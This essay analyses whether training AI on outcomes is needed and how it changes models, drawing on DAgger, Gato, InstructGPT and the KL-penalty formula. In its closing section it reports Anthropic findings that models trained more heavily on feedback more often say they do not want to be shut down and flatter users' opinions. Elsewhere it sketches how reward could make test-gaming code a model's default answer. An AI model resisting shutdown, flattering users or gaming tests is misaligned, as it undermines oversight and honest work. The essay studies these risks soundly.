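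| With corrections, when one error costs at most 1 ($u = 1$) | 0.1 |
| With corrections, when one error costs at most 5 ($u = 5$) | 0.5 |
| With corrections, when one error can ruin the whole task ($u = 100$) | 10 |

The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a constant and requires more rounds of correction as $u$ and $T$ grow. The last row matters for real work because some errors can't be undone. Corrections help a great deal when the error is deleting a file that an expert could restore in a minute, but they give no better guarantee when it is emailing the customer database to a stranger, because even the expert can't recover from that.

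DAgger beat earlier imitation methods in tests on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. In the Mario tests, the expert it imitated was a near-optimal planning program.

In this procedure, the expert only supplies actions and nobody scores the attempts, so it is still imitation. Compounding errors are therefore not, by themselves, a reason to use outcome-based reward. DeepSeek's method for merging its specialists into V4 closely resembles DAgger, with the specialists as the experts, except that they had learned partly by reinforcement.

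DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action wherever the learner ends up. This is easy for a racing game. For a research project that has run for three months, the expert would repeatedly have to understand messy, half-finished work that they didn't do and say what to do next. If nobody can do the task, there is no such expert. The compounding argument then becomes the missing-demonstrations argument, and I think the two are considerably stronger together than either is alone.

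It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Unlike a recording of a careful driver, their training data is full of people making mistakes, noticing them and correcting them, which ought to make recovery easier. Still, models have at times behaved much like the drifting car. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes Anthropic's model Claude wandering for hours through Pokémon levels that a person could finish in minutes, forgetting where it was and getting stuck in loops. According to the post, people usually do better on a hard task when given more time, whereas models' results level off.

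### Effective horizon length

So far, long tasks look like a problem for imitation. But they are a problem for reinforcement learning too, and Cotra had tried to put a number on it in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. (The report is often called "Bio Anchors", because it estimates the computing power needed for training by comparison with biology, mainly the human brain.)

Training works by making a small change to a model and keeping it if the model does better. Cotra defined the *effective horizon length* of a task as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether such a change helped or hurt. She measured it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience from the model's point of view. In next-token prediction, the effect of a change can be seen almost at once, so the effective horizon is about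 one second. If the task is to found a company, it might take years to see the result, and even then it might have been luck. The horizon is also longer when rewards are rare, measurements are noisy, or the situations that matter most seldom come up.

The amount of experience needed for training grows in proportion to the length of the task. If a model needs a billion samples and each takes a second, it needs about 32 years of experience, which a data centre can supply. If each sample takes an hour, it needs about 114,000 years. AI Futures Project give the example of a billion video games at ten hours each, and add that a billion video games don't exist.

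Effective horizon depends on how often a model gets feedback, so it can be much shorter than the task itself. A month of programming consists of hundreds of thousands of keystrokes, and an imitator gets feedback on every one of them, while a model that learns only from whether the finished program works gets feedback once. On this measure, learning a long task takes less training compute by imitation than by reinforcement.

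Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists who doubted the standard AI risk story, took this argument further in their November 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They note that if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, a model gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. They add that a chess program can return to a position and try another move, which is seldom possible in the real world.

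This is a good objection to reinforcement learning from scratch, but Alex learns to imitate people first, which lowers its chance of failing at each step. If imitation lowered that chance from 1% to 0.1%, Alex would get through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, which would give many successful attempts to reinforce. So on long tasks, reinforcement learning depends on imitation at least as much as it replaces it.

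In August 2022, a month after the Magma post, Cotra revised her view of how much long-horizon training was necessary. She had previously thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Training that ability might require having the model master hard things from start to finish many times, with each attempt lasting as long as it would take a person. This had raised her median estimate of the effective horizon to several subjective hours.

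She hadn't seen much evidence in the intervening two years that this kind of training was coming to require less compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. If AI could automate most AI research, progress would speed up enough to produce more efficient learners later, and programming seemed learnable from short samples. She now also gave significant weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model, with a reinforcement stage that used far less data than the prediction stage. Together with several other changes, this moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

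That revision weakens the case for premise 1, because the more of the work a model can learn from short samples, the less clear it is that developers need to add long-horizon reinforcement learning. They might still add it, and Cotra still thought the most likely scenario involved some reinforcement.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that her report was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. That error would have made her dates too late whatever the right effective horizon was.

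### Training on what one wants

The third argument is that developers have an obvious reason to train models on results if they can measure them. A company that sells software, for example, cares whether the software works, not whether the model typed what an employee would have typed. Cotra assumes throughout that Magma reasons this way.

Rewarding a model's work is also easier for people than demonstrating the work themselves. They can reward a proof just by checking it, without having to find it first. In another context, Barak and Edelman similarly observe that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although discovering it took thousands of years.

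I find this the most convincing of the three arguments because it assumes the least. Training on results only has to add something worth paying for, even if imitation has no ceiling and errors don't compound. But for the same reason, the argument supports only half of premise 1. It implies that developers will use reinforcement learning, but not that transformative research is impossible without it.

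Barak and Edelman's essay is mainly about whether developers need systems that pursue results over *long* periods. They divide work by how soon one can judge it. A bridge design, a piece of software or a scientific paper can be judged on its own merits, so they call the goal of producing one short-term. A strategy for a company or a country can't be assessed with any confidence until somebody has carried it out. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI with long-term goals will exist. But they think humans would lose control only if such AI were much more useful than the alternative in several key domains, and they doubt that it would be.

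Barak and Edelman imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive who uses short-term AI systems as engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage, because the world becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Past a certain point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, as happens in weather forecasting.

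Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence about people from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. If long-range strategy rewarded raw cognitive ability, Barak and Edelman would expect the executives to come from the top 0.1%.

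I don't think the Swedish figures are strong evidence. They describe whom companies appoint, within the narrow range of human ability, and an AI executive's advantage might come from speed or from being able to run every department itself. One reader objected that scientists also pursue long-term programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, when it was far from obvious that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Another reader pointed out that the essay's argument fails if an AI system can find even one long-range strategy that beats people.

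The essay challenges premise 1 less than it challenges the later premises. Barak and Edelman expect AI to outdo people at software engineering and some parts of scientific discovery, which is most of what Magma wanted. Their example of a short-term system, an AI programmer rewarded when its code passes the tests, uses outcome-based reinforcement learning. They dispute that this kind of training would produce long-term *goals*, which is the subject of premise 4.

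The forecasters were less accurate about technique. In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had mostly come from other methods. By 2026, developers such as DeepSeek were routinely using reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and command-line tasks.

### What drove the progress on long tasks

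If premise 1 is right, models should have improved at long tasks once developers began rewarding results, and by more than better imitation would explain. The timing of their improvement fits this prediction reasonably well.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It calls this the model's time horizon. This differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns the data needed for training. At an 80% success rate, AI Futures Project put GPT-4's time horizon at about a minute and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, at about fifteen. METR found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. It suggested that outcome-based reinforcement learning could explain the speed-up.

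METR also raised the possibility that developers were making the easy gains first, in which case growth would slow once those ran out. There was little sign of that by early 2026. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a forecaster's review of their own predictions, gives a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, now at a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year. The forecaster doesn't take that number literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person.

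A trend that reinforcement learning could explain may also have other causes. The AI Futures Project suggests that models may be acquiring general skills, such as breaking a project into parts, that make each further increase in task length easier than the last. Larger and better pretrained models could also contribute.

The GPT-5 release in August 2025 bears on that last point. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably didn't build GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from more pretraining compared with more reinforcement learning. I count this as only slight evidence for premise 1, because it infers OpenAI's opinion from a guess about how GPT-5 was built.

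Other gains come from outside training. A later post from the same AI safety group, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), predicts significant improvements in usefulness from fairly simple changes to scaffolding, the ordinary software that surrounds a model and organises its work. That the tasks in the title are easy to verify hints at a role for outcome-based reward, which works best on such tasks. Good scaffolding also helps most on them, because a system that can check its own work can discard a failed attempt and start again. This is another way to stop errors from compounding, and it requires no expert or further training.

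To separate these causes, one could train two copies of the same pretrained model with equal computing power, one on demonstrations and corrections and the other on rewards, and compare them on long tasks. The comparison would still be hard to interpret if the demonstrations came from models like DeepSeek's specialists, because the imitator would benefit indirectly from the rewards used to train those models.

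## Gato, a generalist trained by imitation alone

Gato was the best counterexample in 2022 to the idea that a general agent needs reinforcement learning. DeepMind announced it in May of that year, two months before Cotra's post. The single network could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a conversation, though fairly poorly, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) reports 604 tasks in all. DeepMind trained Gato only to predict what its demonstrators had done, and never gave it a reward. But Gato is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because most of those demonstrators had been trained by reinforcement learning.

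### Button presses as tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, and Gato's designers encoded everything an agent sees and does as one such sequence. Text becomes word pieces numbered 0 to 31,999. A picture becomes a row of 16-by-16-pixel patches in reading order. A button press is already a whole number, so it stays as it is.

Joint positions and motor commands are harder to turn into tokens because they vary continuously. Reed and colleagues compress these values into the range from −1 to 1 where necessary, divide the range into 1,024 equal bins, and number the bins from 32,000 upwards. A motor command of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768, which the network treats like any other token.

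A recorded game then reads as an observation, a separator, an action, the next observation, and so on. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is the pretraining formula with one addition, the mask $m_t$. The mask is 1 if the token is text or an action, and 0 if it is something the agent merely observed. Gato therefore loses nothing by failing to predict the next frame of a game or where the robot's arm will end up. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument that a predictor has to work out results in advance. It applies to Gato's text, but in the games Gato only has to guess which button the player pressed, and predicting the consequences is useful only if it helps with that guess.

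Gato uses the same weights for every task, so its input has to indicate which task to do. Often the image is enough, and when it isn't, a prompt shows which task is meant. In training, the researchers began a quarter of the sequences with an excerpt from another episode by the same demonstrator on the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode, which showed the finished task. When Gato is deployed, an operator gives it a successful demonstration as the prompt. Gato then produces an action one token at a time, the game or robot carries it out, and the new observation is added to the sequence.

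The sequence can hold only 1,024 tokens. An Atari frame takes 20 patches, so with a separator and an action each step uses about 22 tokens, and the sequence covers roughly the last 46 steps. That is enough for most Atari games. But Gato provides little evidence about premise 1 on long tasks, because a system that forgets everything older than 46 steps could not run a research project, however its developers trained it.

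### Where the demonstrations came from

Games, simulators and robots supplied about 85% of Gato's training data, weighted by how often the researchers sampled it. The rest was text that people had written and images they had captioned.

For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps and kept a random sample of about 20,000 episodes from that training. For the three-dimensional mazes of DeepMind Lab, it trained one agent by reinforcement learning on 18 levels, then recorded that agent playing those levels and more than 200 others. Some demonstrators weren't trained by reinforcement learning, such as the hand-written program used for BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. That program had access to information that Gato didn't have.

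DeepMind had done most of the reinforcement learning in other networks before Gato's training began. Oliver Sourbut notes in his sceptical post *Gato's Generalisation* that Gato's demonstrators had four times as much experience per game as DQN, DeepMind's early Atari-playing system, had needed.

Gato still has some bearing on premise 1, because its method doesn't require demonstrators that learned from reward. One commenter on *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists other possible demonstrators: a person, a search program too slow to run live, or an agent that sees the exact position of every object in a simulator. In the last case, the network that copies the agent learns to act from camera images alone, so it can do a job in the real world that the agent can't.

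Gato shows that the final stage of building a generalist can be pure imitation, if there are experts to imitate. Obtaining those experts is a separate problem, and the harder one when the task is research. A developer in Magma's position could record human scientists, though the record would have gaps, or could first train specialists by reinforcement and then merge them. DeepSeek took the second route with V4.

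### Breadth, transfer and beating the teacher

Gato is much more impressive on breadth than on anything else. Reed and colleagues score each control task on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the demonstrator gets 100%:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Gato} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}.$$

If random play earns 10 points in a game and the expert earns 110, the halfway mark is 60. Gato passed the halfway mark on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, about three-quarters.

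| Test | Gato | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 51 Atari games | Matches or beats the average person on 23 | 44 games for a network of the same design trained only on Atari |
| Stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes, real robot | About 50% success | 49% for a specialised system |
| Stacking a different pair of colours, after fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations | 60% success | 0.5% for imitation from scratch |

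Half of an expert's score is not a high standard, and Gato's 1.18 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave it room to store many separate skills. Sourbut points out that DQN played Atari with little more than a million parameters per game. Six hundred networks of that size would be about half as big as Gato, though captioning and conversation need much larger ones. The result is still useful because it showed that one network can hold this many skills without them seriously interfering with each other, which was not obvious beforehand.

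The researchers also trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger versions did better for the same amount of training data. They stopped at 1.18 billion because the network had to react fast enough to control a real robot. A trend across three sizes is not enough to predict what a model a hundred times larger would do.

A general agent would differ from a collection of specialists by transferring what it has learned to new tasks, and the evidence that Gato does this is mixed at best. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training: swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly task for a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a maze, and Atari boxing. They then fine-tuned 364-million-parameter versions of Gato on demonstrations of each task, and compared versions pretrained on different data with a network that had no pretraining.

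Pretraining on closely related tasks sped up learning on the pole and the robot arm. Pretraining on unrelated data mostly made no difference. In the maze, pretraining on text and images alone helped somewhat, perhaps because the maze looks natural enough that learning to caption photographs was useful there. In boxing, every pretrained version did worse than the network that started from scratch. The researchers suggest this is because the game looks too different from everything else in the data.

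The Atari comparison in the table supports the same conclusion, because Gato did much worse than the network trained only on Atari. If learning hundreds of other tasks had made Gato better at Atari, it should have beaten that network. Gato may have lacked the capacity, or had too little practice at each game, but nothing in this result suggests that playing one kind of game taught it something general about pursuing goals.

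The robot result is the best evidence on the other side. People produced the 500 demonstrations by steering the arm, and a network with no earlier training learned almost nothing from them. Gato, trained on the demonstrations and some simulated examples, succeeded 60% of the time. Its earlier training included stacking blocks of other colours, so this is transfer between similar tasks, the kind the held-out tests also support.

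Gato generally did not surpass its demonstrators. It scored above the average person in 23 Atari games, but the agents it copied scored higher still, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge. The Atari-only network fell short of the average person in seven games, and its demonstrators had fallen short in the same seven. The chess models that outplayed the people they copied could average out the blunders of many different players. Gato learned each Atari game from recordings of a single agent. These came from different stages of the agent's training, but they probably still left less variety to average over.

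Reed and colleagues proposed closing the gap with the demonstrators through a larger network or offline reinforcement learning. Offline reinforcement learning trains on recordings, as imitation does, but uses the recorded rewards to favor the actions that worked.

### The argument over what it meant

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of the paper's authors, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over" and that the rest was about scale. Many people took him to mean that a bigger Gato would be artificial general intelligence. But The Decoder quotes him as also calling for better memory, innovative data and "on/offline", which presumably refers to learning from an agent's own experience as well as from recordings. If so, de Freitas did not expect imitation of fixed recordings to be enough.

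His colleagues were more careful. Jackie Kay told MIT Technology Review, in *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model*, that predicting whether Gato was on the way to general intelligence was like predicting the stock market. Reed said that most machine-learning researchers would avoid answering that question.

The critic Gary Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, but granted that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. Marcus objected to deep learning in general, because he thought its mistakes showed that it doesn't really work. According to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought some fundamental concepts were missing. Neither objection has much to do with the choice between imitation and reinforcement.

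Jacob Andreas of MIT told MIT Technology Review that Gato is a generalist because it can do many things, but that this is very different from being able to adapt to tasks unlike those it was trained on. Gato's results on held-out tasks support this distinction.

Sourbut went further, arguing as a deliberate devil's advocate that Gato was no more general than the collection of experts it imitated, and that DeepMind should have presented it as *distillation*, the copying of one or more trained models into another. He guessed that Gato recognises each task by surface features of the input and then mostly handles each one separately, without anything like a general planning ability. He proposed checks, such as testing how early in the network one can tell which task it is doing. Until someone runs such tests this remains a guess, but it fits the boxing result well.

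A machine-learning researcher in the comments on *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* compared Gato to a cloud storage folder full of trained agents, plus a short script that picks which one to run. On this view, anyone with a new task should fine-tune the single agent closest to it, which avoids the expense of training Gato, and Gato's generality is worth nothing unless it beats this method. The researcher agreed that transfer between tasks might appear with more scale, but thought a developer with more computing power would still do better to spend it on related tasks than on everything at once.

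Enthusiasts in a LessWrong thread on the paper argued that if developers can build specialists for a thousand tasks, they can now convert recordings of those specialists into tokens and train one model to do all the tasks. One commenter estimated that training Gato had cost only about $49,000 at public prices, against more than $11 million for PaLM, a large language model that Google released that spring. A sceptic in the thread didn't dispute that Gato would improve steadily if DeepMind scaled it up, but expected most of the added intelligence to come from the new demonstrations. Both sides can be right, in which case Gato is cheap to extend to new tasks as long as somebody keeps supplying experts for it to imitate.

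### When developers added the agent's own experience

In October 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, concluded that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework", though its authors expected scale to help. Hardly anyone tried to test this by building a much broader Gato. In February 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. Researchers had instead begun building on large pretrained models of text and images to avoid training a general policy from scratch.

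They also began to train on data from their agents' own attempts. DeepMind's RoboCat, a robot-arm system from June 2023 based on Gato's design, started with between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task. A fine-tuned copy then practised the task about 10,000 times on average, and DeepMind added these attempts to the training data for the next version. The first version succeeded 36% of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and a later version more than doubled that rate. The later version had also trained on a wider range of tasks, so its own practice doesn't explain all of the improvement.

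The SIMA agents, which follow spoken or written instructions in video games, changed in a similar way. In 2024, DeepMind trained the first to imitate people playing with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2, from November 2025, began with human demonstrations but could then practise in a new game without any. Google's Gemini model proposed tasks and estimated a reward for each attempt, and DeepMind trained later versions on the results. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA, but it was also built around Gemini, a far more capable model than any in its predecessor, so the improvement doesn't show how much the practice helped.

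*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), by Andrew Szot and colleagues, presents GEA, an agent that handles robot arms, navigation, games and computer interfaces. Supervised training on demonstrations made GEA capable, but the data lacked diversity and the agent was rarely robust to its own mistakes, which is the compounding-error problem. The team therefore added online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from reward while it acts. The finished GEA picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated homes 83% of the time and beat a specialist that had learned by reinforcement with access to the simulator's exact state. That success rate reflects pretraining and demonstrations as well as reinforcement. According to *OmniActor* (2025), NaviMaster, a 2025 agent for both screens and physical navigation, also learns by reinforcement, with a reward that accounts for distance.

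The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a clearer measurement in November 2025. It had a robot model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, practise jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, while people stepped in to correct some of its mistakes. On some of the hardest jobs, learning from this experience more than doubled the robot's work rate and roughly halved its failure rate.

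The method is closer to Gato's than the word "reinforcement" suggests. A second network estimates whether each recorded action made success more or less likely, and the robot model learns to predict actions given that estimate as a label. To use the model, one enters the label for good actions, much as one enters a high reward into a Decision Transformer. The model still learns by supervised prediction, but many of the recordings are now of its own attempts, and their results determine which actions it learns to favour.

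## Whether human feedback adds behaviour or brings out what pretraining left

The main objection to premise 2, the claim that reinforcement learning changes a model substantially, is that feedback only brings out what pretraining had already put there. The reward goes to text that the model itself wrote, so training can only strengthen behaviour the model has already produced. If so, the finished product is still a predictor underneath, and the second stage of training is a less likely source of new and dangerous goals.

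### What a base model could already do

Training *elicits* a behaviour if the base model could already produce it, and *instills* the behaviour if the base model could not. But as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle it could write any finite text. A usable definition therefore has to limit how much effort goes into searching for the behaviour in the base model.

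One way to check whether the base model could already do something is to search for a prompt that makes it do it. Suppose a base model repairs the averaging function whenever the request follows three examples of requests and good repairs. If training then makes the model repair the function without the examples, the training has brought out an ability the model already had.

Another way is to sample many times. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

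$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model writes a particular repair on average once in a thousand attempts, its chance of writing it at least once is about 1% in ten attempts, 63% in a thousand and 99% in five thousand. Whether the repair is within the model's reach therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

Both tests are conclusive only when they succeed. A prompt that works proves the pretrained model already had the ability, but a failed search may just have been too short. Even after a thousand failures in a row, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

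The budget of attempts matters most on long tasks. If a job takes 100 decisions in a row and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the job about once in 38,000 attempts. Training that raises that rate to 99% will let it finish 37% of the time. The training elicited each decision, since the base model already usually got it right, but the ability to do the whole job is new on any realistic budget.

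These tests measure abilities, but premise 2 is also about tendencies, meaning what a model does when the prompt isn't designed to elicit a particular behaviour. A base model can write a blackmail letter if the preceding text calls for one. Training that made it send such letters to customers would add no ability, but it would be a large change in the model's behaviour. Detecting a change in tendency requires comparing how often the model does something before and after training.

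### InstructGPT

When Cotra wrote her post in July 2022, the best-known model trained on human feedback was OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some of about 13,000 training prompts and ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The final reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT.

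The contractors then judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

A model a hundred times smaller has not learned more than GPT-3, so the first comparison mostly shows how poorly GPT-3 used what it had learned. GPT-3 often continued the text of a request instead of fulfilling it, as the base model did with the averaging function.

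The researchers also tried to get better behaviour out of GPT-3 by prompting. Two of them each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of a request, and they kept the attempt that the reward model scored highest. Against GPT-3 with this prefix, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. Under the formula that relates preferences to reward, its lead fell from about 1.7 points to about 0.9. So a short search for a prompt recovered roughly half of what training had achieved. Training may have added the other half, or a longer search might have found it.

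InstructGPT also followed instructions of kinds that its fine-tuning had hardly covered. More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, and very little of it was code. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts in French. When asked what a list was for in a short program, InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. GPT-3 responded with four multiple-choice options, though it answered correctly in about half of its attempts. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurs.

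The model's French must have come from pretraining, because forty mostly English-speaking contractors could not have taught it. The feedback made the model more inclined to do as the user asks, even on tasks where nobody had given feedback. This supports the view that feedback brings out abilities the model already has. It is less reassuring about tendencies, because rewarding a model on one set of tasks can alter what it does on others.

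InstructGPT seems to have tended towards compliance more than good behaviour. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when prompted for respectful text, but much more toxic when prompted for toxic text.

Feedback also strengthened at least one unwanted habit. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets, while InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this kind of hedging by telling contractors to reward modesty about what one knows, which taught the reward model to reward hedging in general.

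OpenAI suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) that training on human feedback "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. Its reason was that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. That suggests a limit on how much the training could teach, but it doesn't test what the model learned. The prompting result is better evidence for the same conclusion.

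### Following instructions without reinforcement

In 2021 two groups got models to follow instructions fairly well using supervised training alone, a method now called instruction tuning. Because reinforcement learning wasn't needed to get that far, it is harder to argue that it adds the behaviour.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google rewrote the examples in about 60 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and summarising, as instructions with answers, and trained a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, to predict the answers. They tested it on whole types of task kept out of training, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without seeing any examples of the new tasks. Victor Sanh and colleagues applied the same idea to an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, which matched or beat GPT-3 on most of the tasks held back from its training. In October 2022 Google extended the method to 1,836 tasks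 and a 540-billion-parameter model, Flan-PaLM, which scored better than the same model without instruction tuning.

These tests had short, checkable answers. On prompts written by OpenAI's customers, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN data 78% of the time, and to one trained on T0's data 79% of the time. Most of the difference does not seem to come from reinforcement, because a GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, also without reinforcement, did better than both too. The likelier reason is the training data. Answering questions and sorting texts into categories made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

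Reinforcement added something beyond the demonstrations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the demonstration-only model of the same size about 73% of the time. The experiment can't show whether more demonstrations would have closed that gap.

### One character out of many

Instruction tuning fits well with a view of base models popularised by *Simulators*, which a writer using the name janus published on LessWrong in September 2022. Janus compared a base model to a physics engine, which uses the same rules about how one state follows another to simulate a falling stone or a flying bird. A base model has learned rules about how text continues, and it uses them to simulate whatever characters the text contains.

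On this view, the model has no goals, though the characters it writes may. The same network can write both a chess robot that wants to stay switched on and an engineer trying to switch it off. This would explain why base models seem to lack the consistent aims the classic argument assumes, even though they can describe such aims fluently.

Feedback training then makes the model play one character, the helpful assistant, nearly all the time. Pretraining supplied all the characters the model can play, so feedback only brings this one out. How reassuring this is depends on whether a character the model always plays is still only a character. If the assistant is always running and has aims, those aims will govern what the system does. An outside observer could not distinguish a model that wants something from one that permanently simulates someone who wants it.

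The picture also depends on the assumption that feedback training only chooses among characters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how one might use predictive models safely, discusses a mathematical result that makes this idea precise for one common kind of training.

### Where training with a penalty ends up

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) starts with the case where a developer maximises only reward. The best policy is then to write the single highest-scoring text every time. This is true even if the reward captures exactly what people like, because giving any probability to the second-best text lowers the average reward. In practice, models trained this way tend to become repetitive and less fluent.

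Developers therefore usually subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the starting model's probability of writing text $x$, $\pi(x)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(x)$ the reward. The training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

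$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $r(x)$ and put the result into the expression for $J$. Everything then collapses to

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on AI agents, includes the same proof for whole sequences of states.

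The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and the trained model is the prior updated on that evidence. Each text's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Suppose the base model has three ways of continuing a page that contains the broken averaging function. The first column of percentages gives the base model's probability for each, and the other columns give the probabilities that training would eventually reach under three strengths of penalty.

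| Continuation | Reward | Base model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user complains of the same crash | 0 | 90% | 76% | 44% | 0.03% |
| A repair that still fails on an empty list | 1 | 9.9% | 23% | 36% | 0.4% |
| A full repair with a clear explanation | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 20% | 99.5% |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor for the full repair is $e^{6}$, or about 400. This raises the full repair from one answer in a thousand to one in five, though the complaint is still the most likely answer. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the factor is $e^{15}$, more than three million, and the full repair goes from the rarest answer to nearly all of them.

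All of this counts as elicitation under the sampling test, since the base model would very probably have written the full repair at least once in five thousand attempts. But a user who sees one answer at a time would think they had a different model. The formula also works the same way whatever the rare answer is, so if the text with reward 3 were code that recognises the test lists, cheating would become the model's standard reply.

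The formula allows training to go far beyond the base model. If the base model would write a certain text once in a trillion attempts, and that text earns a reward of 6 while everything else earns 0, the formula with $\beta$ at 0.2 gives the text a probability of about 91%. But training learns from texts the model actually writes, and it would practically never write this one. That limit can protect the developer or hold the developer back. The formula describes where perfect training would end, and real training may not be able to get there.

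The formula also differs from practice in other ways. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities in how reward grows as a model moves away from its starting point. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so feedback on one prompt also changes the answers to others. English feedback could improve a French story this way, which the formula doesn't predict.

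### Stated goals after feedback training

In December 2022 Ethan Perez, who also worked on the penalty formula, and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write 154 datasets of test questions, then put the questions to models that differed in size and in how much feedback training they had received. Many questions offered two answers, one of which expressed a particular wish or opinion.

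With more feedback training, the models became more likely to say that they did not want to be shut down. They also expressed stronger political views on subjects such as immigration and gun rights. Even before feedback training, large models tended to tell users what their stated opinions suggested they would like to hear, and the training did not remove this tendency.

The shutdown result is what we would expect from Omohundro's chess robot example, and it is the best evidence from 2022 against the idea that bringing out behaviour left by pretraining is harmless. It is still fairly weak evidence about goals, because the models were answering a questionnaire, and a model that says it would rather keep running may do nothing to avoid being shut down.

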